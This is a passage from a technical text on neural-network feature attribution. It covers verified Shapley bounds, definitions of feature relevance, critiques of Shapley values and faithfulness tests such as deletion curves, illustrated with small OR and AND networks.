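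With the combined bounds, EVA had the best deletion, insertion and fidelity results of the nine methods compared on MNIST. The most similar method, Greedy-AS, looks for worst cases by repeatedly attacking the network and took about 260 times as long. On CIFAR-10 photographs, EVA's fidelity was 0.352, while the best of the ten other methods reached 0.157. The sampling version of EVA did better, at 0.397, but took about 15 times as long, so the main benefit of verification there was speed.

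Verification was too slow for the large photographs in ImageNet. For these, Fel and colleagues sampled altered images, recorded the range of each activation in the second-to-last layer, and propagated bounds only from there to the output. Sampled ranges can miss extreme values, so this version has no guarantee for the whole network. It scored best on insertion, but several simpler methods beat it on deletion.

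EVA can also target one chosen rival class and treat increases and decreases in brightness separately. For a picture of a 4, this shows where adding or removing ink would most shift the prediction toward 9. Fel (2024) reports in the thesis *Sparks of Explainability* that attribution methods helped real users find biases in simple settings but were of little use in complex ones.

### From a box of inputs to a set of coalitions

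Bound propagation can give limits on relevance scores as well as on outputs. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) uses interval bound propagation to limit the values that gradient-based explanations can take at nearby inputs. In the OR network, the derivative for $x_1$ is 1 when $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$ and 0 when it is smaller. If each feature can move by 0.04, $x_1$ stays larger and the derivative stays at 1, but if each can move by 0.1, the limits widen to [0, 1].

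Shapley values pose a different problem, because even a single input has too many feature sets, or coalitions, to evaluate one by one. Verified SHAP, by Boetius and colleagues, bounds many coalitions at once. The Shapley value of feature i is a weighted average of its contributions, $\Delta_i(S) = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, over all coalitions S without i. Verified SHAP groups these coalitions into branches, each containing every coalition that includes certain features and excludes certain others, with the rest undecided.

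A verifier needs a box of numbers, not a collection of sets. Verified SHAP therefore gives each feature j a switch $m_j$, which is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and feeds the network

$$m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\,x'_j$$

where $x'_j$ is the baseline value. Letting the undecided switches take any value from 0 to 1 turns a branch into a box. This also admits half-present features, which could loosen the bounds, but on three small datasets Boetius and colleagues found that the effect was marginal.

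If the contributions in branch b lie between $\underline{\Delta}_b$ and $\overline{\Delta}_b$, then

$$\sum_b \Lambda_b\,\underline{\Delta}_b \;\le\; \phi_i \;\le\; \sum_b \Lambda_b\,\overline{\Delta}_b, \qquad \Lambda_b = \frac{1}{(k+1)\binom{k}{r}}$$

where r is the number of features that the branch includes and k is the number it includes or excludes. The weight $\Lambda_b$ is the total Shapley weight of all the coalitions in the branch. The formula gives it directly, so the program never has to list them.

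### Working out $x_1$ in the OR network

The first branch contains all four coalitions without $x_1$, so k and r are 0 and the weight is 1. With a zero baseline, the output is 0.9 when $x_1$ is present, regardless of $x_2$, and $0.8m_2$ when $x_1$ is absent. The contribution of $x_1$ is therefore $0.9 - 0.8m_2$, which lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so these are the first bounds on its Shapley value.

Now split the branch on $x_2$. Each half has weight 1/2. The contribution is exactly 0.1 where $x_2$ is present and exactly 0.9 where it is absent, so

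$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.1) + \tfrac12(0.9) = 0.5$$

The two branches replace four coalitions. With 17 more unused features, the same two branches would replace $2^{19} = 524,288$ coalitions. Splitting on $x_3$ instead would not tighten the bounds, which would stay at [0.1, 0.9] in both halves. Verified SHAP estimates which feature the contribution is most sensitive to and splits on that feature.

If the network is linear throughout a branch, the contribution is the same for every coalition in that branch, and linear bounds give its exact value. A fully linear model therefore needs no splits. In the worst case, splitting continues until each branch contains one coalition, which takes as long as listing them all. But the bounds are valid at every stage, so a user can stop early.

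### How far Verified SHAP reaches

Boetius and colleagues compared Verified SHAP with a program that lists every coalition. They used networks trained on tabular data, and the marginal value function with 100 background rows. The table gives median times for ten inputs. "Within 10%" means no score can differ from the midpoint of its bounds by more than 10% of the network's output. A dash means the method ran out of memory or reached the 600-second limit.

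| Dataset (features) | Listing all coalitions | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit (20) | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom (22) | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Auto (25) | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer (30) | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing (38) | – | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar (60) | – | 13 s | – | – |

Listing every coalition of features is faster for small problems but failed above 20 features. Verified SHAP gave exact values for problems with up to $2^{25}$ coalitions and useful bounds for the Sonar dataset, which has $2^{60}$.

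A 10% bound is too wide to rank features whose scores are close. In the OR network, it would give 0.5 ± 0.09 for $x_1$ and 0.4 ± 0.09 for $x_2$, and these ranges overlap. If Sonar's 60 features shared the output equally, each would get less than 2% of it, so a 10% bound can pick out only a feature with an unusually large score. For one Sonar input, a 400-second run narrowed the bounds to about 1.1%, which could separate more features.

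The number of features doesn't determine how hard it is to find tight bounds. Verified SHAP found none for three datasets: Hepatitis C, Lung Cancer and Online News. The Hepatitis C network has 28 features and two hidden layers of 8 neurons, and is smaller than the Sonar network in both respects. Users can recognize hard cases early, because the width of the first bounds strongly predicts how many branches the method will need.

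Boetius and colleagues explained the network's score for class 4 on an MNIST image of a 2, using an 8 by 8 grid and a zero baseline. Although there are $2^{64}$ coalitions, computing the exact relevance scores took 34 seconds, and the main pattern was visible after 25. The verifier saved time by showing that the value function was constant across large groups of coalitions. The black background probably helped, since cells that already equal the baseline have no effect. The method may be slower on photographs or with other baselines.

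Smooth activation functions slow the method down because the network is no longer piecewise linear. On the Mushroom dataset, computing exact values took 25 seconds with ReLU units and 670 seconds with tanh units. Computing bounds within 1% took only 37 seconds with tanh, so most of the 670 seconds went into tightening the bounds beyond 1%.

Researchers can also use exact values to check sampling estimators on neural networks with more than 20 features. In tests, KernelSHAP and TreeMSR both ran out of GPU memory before matching the accuracy of Verified SHAP. On one dataset of credit card defaults, however, even 100 runs of KernelSHAP took 123 seconds, compared with 133 for the exact computation. Sampling remains the practical choice when a moderate error is acceptable.

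### Confidence intervals

Sampling estimators can report an interval as well, but of a different kind. *SHAP@k* (2023) gives the usual formula for a score estimated T times:

$$\hat\phi_i \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\hat\phi_i$ is the average estimate and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the estimates. If the samples are large enough, intervals computed this way contain the true score about 95% of the time. With 60 features, about three intervals would miss on average, and nothing would show which three. A guaranteed bound never misses, provided that the software is correct.

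With small samples, a 95% interval can contain the true score much less than 95% of the time. In the OR network, a random feature order gives $x_1$ a contribution of either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability, so its true score is 0.5. With 100 orders, the interval is typically about 0.5 ± 0.08. With three orders, there is a one in four chance that all three give the same contribution, and the formula then gives an interval of zero width at 0.9 or 0.1. Verified SHAP's first bounds, [0.1, 0.9], are much wider, but they contain the true score.

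KernelSHAP originally gave no intervals for its scores. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, obtained them by making several small estimates during a large run, measuring how much these varied, and scaling the variance down in proportion to the larger sample. They confirmed this scaling in experiments but could prove it only for a modified KernelSHAP, which needed 40 to 422 times as many samples on four datasets, even when both versions used paired sampling. In one example, *Shapley Values* (2025) found that the theoretical error for sampled KernelSHAP was already accurate at 256 samples.

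Covert and Lee also propose a rule that stops sampling when the largest standard deviation falls below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Applying this rule to random feature orders in the OR network would require about 6,400 orders, whereas Verified SHAP needs one split per score.

One advantage of confidence intervals is that they can include uncertainty about the background data. A marginal Shapley value is the average of single-baseline Shapley values, one for each background row, so Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, calculate an interval from the spread of these values. They explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour. With 100 background rows, the 95% interval for the score of the hour-of-day feature ran from −36 to 15, so the sign of the score was unclear. With the full test set as background, the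 interval ran from 0.0 to 5.1.

Verified SHAP treats its background rows as fixed, so a score that is exact for one set of 100 rows could differ noticeably from the exact score for another 100. Someone who wants the score for the whole population needs more rows, or a confidence interval in addition to the guaranteed bounds. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) constructs intervals for a different quantity, the average size of a feature's scores over a population, which describes the model's global behaviour.

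### Precise scores for different questions

A tight bound guarantees that a score is accurate under its definition, but not that the definition, including its baseline, is appropriate. In the OR network, the exact Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0.5 with an all-zero baseline and −0.05 with an all-one baseline, and a verifier can certify both values with zero-width bounds. Boetius and colleagues likewise say that they aim to compute SHAP values exactly, not to defend the axioms behind them.

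The average can also hide large scores when positive and negative ones cancel out. In the bicycle example, the hour's average score was only about 3 because of this, but the hour had the largest score of any feature, ignoring sign, for over 60% of the background rows. A plot of the separate scores shows this, while a narrower interval around the average would not.

Merrick and Taly also explained why a model rejected a high-income loan applicant. Compared with all applications, the applicant's income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each had a relevance score of 0.00. When the comparison was with accepted applications only, the relevance scores were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. All the confidence intervals were no wider than ±0.0007, so sampling error cannot explain the difference. To learn what set them apart from successful borrowers, an applicant needs the comparison with accepted applications.

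## What strong, weak and null relevance mean

Several lines of research grade features as strong, weak or irrelevant, but for different properties. In the range method of Adam and Likas, a feature is strong when few of its values keep the output in the chosen interval, weak when most do, and null when all do. An older use of these words, from research on choosing inputs for a learning algorithm, doesn't concern a trained network.

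### Relevance to the labels in the data

John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, introduced strong and weak relevance as properties of a dataset. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, tied them to the optimal Bayes classifier, an ideal classifier that knows the true probability of every label and picks the most probable one. A feature is strongly relevant if removing it alone makes this classifier worse. Write Y for the label, $X_i$ for the feature and $X_{\text{rest}}$ for all the others. Strong relevance then means that, for some values that can occur together,

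$$p(Y \mid X_i, X_{\text{rest}}) \neq p(Y \mid X_{\text{rest}}).$$

A feature is weakly relevant if it fails this test but passes it with a smaller set S of other features:

$$p(Y \mid X_i, X_S) \neq p(Y \mid X_S) \quad \text{for some } S.$$

A feature that fails both tests is irrelevant.

Kohavi and John's example has five on-off features. $X_4$ is always the opposite of $X_2$, $X_5$ is always the opposite of $X_3$, and the label is 1 when exactly one of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is on. $X_1$ is strongly relevant, because no other feature can replace it. $X_2$ and $X_4$ are weakly relevant, because either can replace the other. $X_3$ and $X_5$ are irrelevant. Kohavi and John also applied four earlier definitions of relevance to this example. Every feature was relevant under one of them, and none was relevant under another.

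To apply these definitions to the OR and AND networks, we use each network's predicted class as the label. If the features are independent and evenly spread over [0, 1], a classifier that uses only $x_2$ is right 75% of the time for either network, while one that uses both $x_1$ and $x_2$ is always right. Both features are therefore strongly relevant, and $x_3$ is irrelevant. But if the data contain only the two inputs from the first section, (0.9, 0.8, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.6), any one feature is enough to determine the label. All three features are then weakly relevant, including $x_3$, which neither network uses.

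We therefore can't infer which features a trained network uses from their relevance to the data. In the five-feature example, a network can reach perfect accuracy with $X_1$ and $X_2$ alone, and an accurate attribution should then give $X_4$ a score of zero. A model may even do best without a strongly relevant feature. Kohavi and John describe a label that is 1 when $X_3$ is on or when $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both on. All three features are strongly relevant, but if the learning algorithm can only output a single "and" rule, its best rule uses $X_3$ alone and is right 87.5% of the time.

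### Relevance to all good linear models

Feature relevance intervals, which Göpfert, Hammer and colleagues proposed in 2018, use the same three grades for a class of models. *FRI* (Pfannschmidt, Göpfert and colleagues, 2019) describes software for this method. The program first fits a linear classifier to the data, with a penalty on the total size of its weights. It then considers every linear classifier whose training error is no larger and whose weights have a total size at most 0.1% larger. For each feature, it finds the smallest and largest absolute weight among these classifiers. Both searches are linear programs, which computers solve quickly.

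A feature is strongly relevant if its smallest weight among good models is above zero, which means every good model uses it. It is weakly relevant if its smallest weight is zero but its largest is not, and irrelevant if both are zero. In the two-input dataset, with each feature rescaled to −1 and 1, a good model needs a total weight of 1 but can divide it among the three features in any way. Each feature's interval is therefore about [0, 1], so all three are weakly relevant, as they are under Kohavi and John's definitions.

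In practice, the largest weight is above zero even for pure noise, because the tolerance for errors allows any feature a small weight. The software therefore shuffles features' values between rows at least 50 times, measures the weights that the shuffled features can get, and classifies a real feature as irrelevant if its largest weight falls within that range.

The method is good at finding substitutes. In *Feature Relevance Bounds for Ordinal Regression*, Pfannschmidt, Jakob and colleagues tested a version for ordered classes on artificial data with one strongly relevant feature and 20 weakly relevant ones. It found all 21, with an F-measure of 1.00 (a measure that penalizes both missed features and false alarms). Lasso, which looks for a small set of useful features, scored 0.26. But the intervals only describe linear models. In Kohavi and John's five-feature example, no single feature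 is correlated with the label, so the best linear model gives every feature a weight of zero and even $X_1$ counts as irrelevant.

### Relevance to one prediction

Formal explanation has its own three terms. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) defines them using abductive explanations, which are the minimal sets of features that guarantee a prediction. A feature is necessary if it is in all of these sets, relevant if it is in at least one, and irrelevant if it is in none.

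One of their examples is a classifier with four on-off features that predicts class 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both on, if $x_1$ and $x_4$ are both on, or if $x_3$ and $x_4$ are both on. At the input (0, 1, 0, 0) it predicts class 0, and the abductive explanations are {$x_1$, $x_3$} and {$x_1$, $x_4$}. So $x_1$ is necessary, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are relevant but not necessary, and $x_2$ is irrelevant. "Irrelevant" here means irrelevant to this prediction, since the classifier does use $x_2$ for other inputs. At (1, 1, 0, 0), for instance, switching $x_2$ off changes the class from 1 to 0.

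*Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) proves that a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the class. If such a change exists, no set of features that omits it can guarantee the class. Otherwise, the other features together guarantee the class, so some abductive explanation leaves the feature out.

Suppose the output is continuous and the output interval O contains exactly the outputs that give the predicted class. Then a feature's range relevance is above zero if and only if the feature is necessary. Strong and weak relevance in Adam and Likas's sense are therefore two degrees of necessity, and null relevance covers both irrelevant features and features that are relevant but not necessary. For example, a feature that another one can replace is weakly relevant in Kohavi and John's sense but usually has null relevance in the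 range method.

| Terms from | $x_1$ and $x_2$ in OR | $x_1$ and $x_2$ in AND | $x_3$ in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam and Likas, class kept | null | 0.5, between weak and strong | null |
| Kohavi and John, evenly spread data | strong | strong | irrelevant |
| Kohavi and John, two-input data | weak | weak | weak |
| Feature relevance intervals, two-input data | weak | weak | weak |
| Formal explanation, full domain | relevant, not necessary | necessary | irrelevant |

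### The same predictions under every method

The next table collects the scores from earlier sections for the input (0.9, 0.8, 0.4). Except where noted in the table, removed features are set to zero and features can take any value in [0, 1].

| Method | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale, LRP ε-rule | (0.9, 0, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0) |
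| SmoothGrad, noise 0.1 | (0.76, 0.24, 0) | (0.24, 0.76, 0) |
| Expected Gradients, two-input data | (0.2, 0.15, 0) | (0.2, 0.15, 0) |
| Occlusion | (0.1, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0.8, 0) |
| Shapley values, LIME with equal weights, DeepLIFT RevealCancel | (0.5, 0.4, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |
| RISE, average subtracted | (0.25, 0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0.2, 0) |
| Conditional Shapley values, two-input data | (0.12, 0.12, 0.12) | (0.12, 0.12, 0.12) |
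| Range relevance, class kept | (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Oscillation, uniform weights | (0.09, 0.005, 0) | (0.32, 0.335, 0) |
| Subinterval sensitivity, moves up to 0.1 | (0.875, 0.125, 0) | (0.125, 0.875, 0) |
| EVA | (0.9, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Formal feature attribution | (½, ½, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

The methods disagree mostly because they treat the other features differently while examining one. Occlusion, range relevance and oscillation leave the others at their actual values. In the OR network, the other feature then keeps the output high, so the scores are zero or small. In the AND network, changing either feature alone can lower the output, so both scores are large. EVA instead lets the other features take their worst values. Holding one feature fixed then preserves the prediction in the OR network but not in the AND network. Shapley values, LIME and RISE average over both situations,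 so they give the two networks similar scores.

Gradient methods' scores differ from the rest for another reason. Most of these methods use only slopes at the input or along one line, where a single feature determines the output. SmoothGrad and subinterval sensitivity cover a small neighbourhood, so they also assign a little relevance to the other feature.

Occlusion gives $x_1$ a score of 0.1 in the OR network and range relevance gives it 0, because only occlusion counts a drop in the class score even when the predicted class stays the same. The nonzero scores for $x_3$ in the conditional row come from the data, in which $x_3$ predicts the other features.

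So in the OR network, three different results for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are all correct. Both features are null by range, because changing either one alone can't change the class. They are relevant but not necessary by logic, because holding either one fixed is enough to guarantee the class. They are positive by Shapley value, because adding either one to an all-zero input raises the score.

### What a zero can mean

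A feature may score zero simply because the network doesn't use it, as with $x_3$. A redundant feature can also score zero, as $x_2$ does under occlusion in the OR network.

Saturation causes gradient methods to assign zero relevance, as in the earlier network that caps $x_1$ at 0.5. Integrated Gradients assigns $x_1$ zero relevance in the AND network for a similar reason.

A score can also be zero because effects cancel. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give an example with three on-off features in which $x_1$ acts as a switch. When $x_1$ is on, the output equals $x_2$, and when it is off, the output equals $x_3$. At the input (1, 1, 1) the output is 1. The Shapley values are based on the average output over all inputs that match this one on the known features. If only $x_2$ is known, the average is 0.75, and learning that $x_1$ is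 on raises it to 1. If only $x_3$ is known, the average is also 0.75, but learning that $x_1$ is on lowers it to 0.5. These changes cancel, and the other two contributions of $x_1$ are zero, so its Shapley value is 0. Yet $x_1$ is relevant in the formal sense, because {$x_1$, $x_2$} is one of the two abductive explanations.

Finally, a feature may be unable to change the class within the domain. This is why formal feature attribution gives $x_1$ a score of zero in the AND network when moves are limited to 0.35. Adam and Likas's second zero-length rule gives zeros for a similar reason, and those zeros don't show what the feature does in combination with others.

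### What a negative score means

A negative score from a removal method means that the feature's actual value lowers the explained output compared with the stand-in values. It doesn't mean that the feature is less relevant than one with a score of zero. In the AND network, the Shapley values are (0.4, 0.4, 0) with an all-zero baseline. With an all-one baseline they are (−0.05, −0.15, 0), because the first two features' actual values, 0.9 and 0.8, are lower than the baseline value of 1. These two features are necessary for class 1 with any baseline.

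The meaning of a score's sign also depends on the output. If a network has one output between 0 and 1 and predicts class 0, a feature with a negative score lowers the output and so supports the prediction.

Gradients have a different sign convention. A gradient's sign shows only whether the class score would rise or fall if the feature increased. Suppose the score is $1 - x_1$ and $x_1$ is 0.2. The gradient is −1, but the low value of $x_1$ supports the class. Replacing it with a typical value of 0.5 lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.5, so occlusion gives $x_1$ a relevance of +0.3. Range relevance, oscillations and formal feature attribution have no signs.

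A negative score may also be sampling error, as it was for the unused feature in one of the earlier KernelSHAP runs.

### The case against Shapley values

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that Shapley values mislead people about which features matter, because they can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. Their example is a small decision tree with four on-off features. It outputs 1 only when $x_1$ is off and exactly one of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ is on.

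At the input (0, 0, 0, 0) the tree outputs 0. Switching on any one of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ changes the output to 1, so all three are necessary. Holding them at 0 guarantees an output of 0 whatever $x_1$ is, so {$x_2$, $x_3$, $x_4$} is the only abductive explanation and $x_1$ is irrelevant. Yet $x_1$ has the largest Shapley value in absolute value, at 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each of the others.

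The 0.172 calculation again uses v(S), the average output over all inputs that agree with this one on the features in S. The contribution of $x_1$ depends only on how many of the other three features are already known to be off.

| Other features known | Average output, $x_1$ unknown | Average output, $x_1$ known | Contribution of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
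| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has a weight of 1/4, so the Shapley value is 11/64, or about 0.172. Learning that $x_1$ is off rules out the half of the inputs where the output is always 0, which doubles the average output. This effect disappears once the other three features are known, but it accounts for most of $x_1$'s Shapley value.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that such cases exist for any number of features from four upwards. The conflict becomes more extreme as the paper's construction gains features. With ten features in place of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$, the irrelevant switch gets about 0.090 and each of the ten necessary features about −0.0095.

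Marques-Silva and Huang also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four on-off features, at all 16 inputs of each, and counted the functions in which Shapley values conflicted with relevance for at least one input. An irrelevant feature had a nonzero Shapley value in 99.7% of the functions and outranked a relevant one in 61.7%. A relevant feature scored zero in 11.9%. An irrelevant feature had the largest score in 1.9% of the functions, but in only 0.16% of the combinations of function and input (1,664 of about a million).

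Marques-Silva and Huang reject the idea that the signs resolve the conflict in the tree. Although $x_1$ pushes towards class 1 while the others push towards the actual prediction, $x_1$ is needed neither to keep the prediction nor to change it. Their count supports them, since an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one that has the same sign in 11.7% of the functions.

### Different questions, different value functions

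A better reply is that the two approaches measure different things. The formal terms describe which features can keep the class fixed or change it at this input. The Shapley value describes how the average output changes as the features become known, and $x_1$ does change it. The result is also consistent with the null player axiom, which requires a score of zero only for features that add nothing to any set. The tree does use $x_1$, since switching it on at the input (0, 1, 0, 0) changes the output from 1 to 0. Capdevielle and Cifuentes call a feature "useful" if changing it alone changes the class for at least one input. By this definition, $x_1$ is useful to the tree although it is irrelevant to the prediction at (0, 0, 0, 0).

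The reply doesn't justify the usual way of reading Shapley values. Marques-Silva and Huang quote earlier work that promotes them as measures of a feature's influence on the prediction, and many users will assume that the prediction depends on a top-ranked feature. The tree shows that this can be false even when the Shapley values are computed exactly. But the examples don't fully support their conclusion that Shapley values for explanation are "fundamentally flawed", because they show only that Shapley values don't measure formal relevance, which they weren't defined to measure. A count over all Boolean functions also doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in trained networks, which have continuous scores.

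Changing the value function removes some of the conflicts. Marques-Silva and Huang suggest that the conflicts come from counting sets of features that an explanation should not allow. One option is to set v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the class and to 0 otherwise, which gives the Shapley–Shubik index from the section on feature sets. Adding an irrelevant feature to a set never creates a guarantee, so the feature always scores zero. Adding a relevant feature creates a guarantee for at least one set and never removes one, so its score is always positive. For the tree, the scores become (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓). For the switch at (1, 1, 1), they become (⅙, ⅔, ⅙), so $x_1$ no longer scores zero.

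Changing only the baseline is less reliable. With a single baseline of all ones, the tree's Shapley values are 0.25 for $x_1$ and −0.083 for each of the others, so $x_1$, the irrelevant feature, still ranks first.

The guarantee-based version also has drawbacks, because it ignores how far the class score moves and is harder to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that any score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features could be used to decide which features are relevant. For one family of logic circuits, ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time but deciding relevance is NP-complete, so no score with this zero property can be computed in polynomial time for all of these circuits unless P = NP.

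### How hard it is to decide

Necessity is much easier to decide than relevance. Huang and colleagues showed that it takes a single check of whether all the other features together guarantee the class. Capdevielle and Cifuentes conclude that necessity can be detected efficiently even for neural networks, since a program only has to run the network once for each value the feature can take. An on-off feature requires one run besides the original prediction. A pixel with 256 brightness levels requires 255, and all 784 pixels of an MNIST image require about 200,000.

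The result depends on each feature having a small, finite number of values. Capdevielle and Cifuentes call it "useless" for numerical features, which can take infinitely many. For decision trees, they instead test one value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds. A ReLU network has no such list of thresholds, but the ExactLine method described earlier can give an exact answer, and bisection usually can too.

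To show that a feature is relevant, a program has to find a set of features that guarantees the class but no longer does so once that feature is removed. There can be exponentially many sets to try, and each check is hard for a neural network. Huang and colleagues place the problem for neural networks in the complexity class $\Sigma_2^P$, which covers problems of finding an object for which a statement holds in every possible case. Relevance is easy to decide for decision trees but NP-hard for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value can never lower the class.

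Counting explanations is even harder. Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that counting the abductive explanations that contain a given feature is #P-complete, even for decision trees with binary features. Formal feature attribution requires this count, so it can be impractical even for models whose relevant features are easy to find.

Proving that a feature is relevant can still be quick with a lucky test order. If the deletion algorithm tests the feature last and keeps it, the feature is relevant. If the algorithm frees it, the feature may still be relevant, because another order might have kept it. In the earlier twelve-feature network, $\max(x_1, \min(x_2, \max(x_3, \dots, x_{12})))$, freeing $x_2$ first gives the explanation {$x_1$}, which omits $x_3$. Freeing $x_1$ first and testing $x_3$ last gives {$x_2$, $x_3$}.

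### Checking a zero before reporting it

These results suggest an order for checking a zero, starting with the tests that take the least computation.

1. Write down the explained output, the baseline or value function, and the domain of each feature. If the method uses random samples, repeat it with new ones. If it is range relevance, check whether a special rule for zero length produced the zero.
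2. Vary the feature alone over its whole domain and record both the score and the class. If the class changes, the feature is necessary, and the zero comes from the method. If only the score changes, report that the feature affects the score but can't change the class alone.
3. If nothing changes, remove other features first and then test this one again, using many random selections. Look at the separate contributions as well as their average, since large positive and negative ones may cancel. In the OR network, removing $x_1$ first reveals a contribution of 0.8 from $x_2$.
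4. Remove likely duplicates together, such as neighbouring pixels or correlated columns. Random selections can miss large groups. If a feature has nine copies and each selection keeps every feature with probability 1/2, only one selection in 512 removes all nine.
5. If the network is small enough for a verifier, run the deletion algorithm several times with the feature last and the others in different orders. If any run keeps the feature, it is relevant.
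6. To find out whether the network uses the feature at all, vary it at many other inputs. A single change in the output proves that it does. Finding no change is only evidence that it doesn't, unless every weight leading out of the feature is zero or a verifier proves that the feature never matters.

The report should then state only what the tests established. For $x_2$ in the OR network, it could say that no value of $x_2$ between 0 and 1 changes the class while $x_1$ stays at 0.9, but that $x_2 = 0.8$ guarantees class 1 even if $x_1$ changes.

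## Testing scores by changing the input

The most common test of whether an attribution is faithful to the network is to change the highest-scoring features, run the network again, and check whether the class score changes as the attribution implies. Occlusion also changes features and reruns the network, but this test starts from a finished attribution, so it works for scores from any method.

### Deleting the chosen features or keeping only them

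An attribution can single out a set R of features, usually the k features with the highest scores. Comprehensiveness is the loss from deleting that set, and sufficiency is the loss from keeping nothing else:

$$\mathrm{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \mathrm{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

Here $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without the features in R, and $x^{R}$ is the input with only those features. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) credits both measures to a 2020 benchmark for text models by DeYoung and colleagues. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency both count in favour of the attribution, although the name "sufficiency" suggests that higher is better.

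The table applies both to the OR and AND networks when the attribution picks out $x_1$ and removed features become zero.

| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the input | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Score without $x_1$ | 0.8 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Score with $x_1$ alone | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0 | 0.8 |

In the OR network, keeping $x_1$ alone preserves the whole score and deleting it lowers the score by only 0.1, so $x_1$ is enough for the output but not needed. In the AND network, deleting $x_1$ lowers the score by the full 0.8 and keeping it alone preserves none of the score, so it is needed but not enough. The two tests therefore give opposite results for the same choice, and both are correct.

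The set {$x_1$, $x_2$} passes both tests in both networks. The set of all three features also passes, although it doesn't separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. Passing is therefore not very informative unless the size of R is fixed in advance.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion avoid the choice of a single k. Deletion removes features one after another, from the highest score to the lowest, and records the class score after each removal. Insertion starts from an empty input and adds features in the same order. The usual summary is the area under the curve, which is roughly the average of the recorded scores. A good ranking gives a low area for deletion and a high one for insertion. A close relative, the area over the perturbation curve, averages the drops instead:

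$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S_k})\big]$$

where $S_k$ contains the k highest-scoring features and L is the number of removals.

With the order $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$, the OR network's outputs during deletion are 0.9, 0.8, 0 and 0, an average of 0.425. During insertion they are 0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, an average of 0.675. The scores only determine the order, so any scores that rank the features this way, including the Shapley values (0.5, 0.4, 0), give the same averages.

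The way ties are broken can change the result. Integrated Gradients gives (0.9, 0, 0), so $x_2$ and $x_3$ are tied. If the software removes $x_3$ before $x_2$, the deletion average rises from 0.425 to 0.625. The insertion average stays at 0.675, because neither feature adds anything once $x_1$ is present. We therefore can't use insertion to detect that the attribution misses the relevance of $x_2$.

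Many benchmarks combine two curves into one number. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. It also produces its ranking by directly optimizing these areas, so a good result on the same curves is expected and is not independent evidence.

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) runs deletion twice on image transformers, removing the 196 patches of each picture once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order. It then subtracts the area for most-relevant-first from the area for least-relevant-first. On ImageNet photographs, its own method, BiCAM, scored 0.382, ahead of AGCAM (0.369), LRP (0.340) and Attention Rollout (0.269). But AGCAM was slightly better at finding the most relevant patches, with a smaller most-relevant-first area (0.161 against 0.165). BiCAM had the higher combined score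 because the patches it ranked lowest mattered less. On these figures, a reader who wants to know which patches drive the prediction would prefer AGCAM, despite its lower combined score.

### Testing the size of the scores

Deletion and insertion ignore how large the scores are. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, treats the attribution φ as a prediction of how far the class score will move:

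$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random change subtracted from the input, and $\phi^{\top} I$ is the drop in the output that the attribution $\phi$ predicts. The formula treats $\phi$ as a rate per unit of change. For scores already in units of the output, such as Shapley values, the predicted drop from removing several features is the sum of their scores.

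The result depends heavily on which changes the tester draws, and the test favours the method whose scores summarize the most similar changes. If each change removes one feature of the OR network, the occlusion scores (0.1, 0, 0) have an infidelity of 0, because occlusion measures exactly the drops these changes cause, and the Shapley values have an infidelity of about 0.11. If the changes cover all seven non-empty sets of features equally often, the Shapley values have the lower infidelity, 0.09 against 0.18 for occlusion. Occlusion's error is large whenever $x_1$ and $x_2$ are removed together, because it predicts a drop of 0.1 and the true drop is 0.9.

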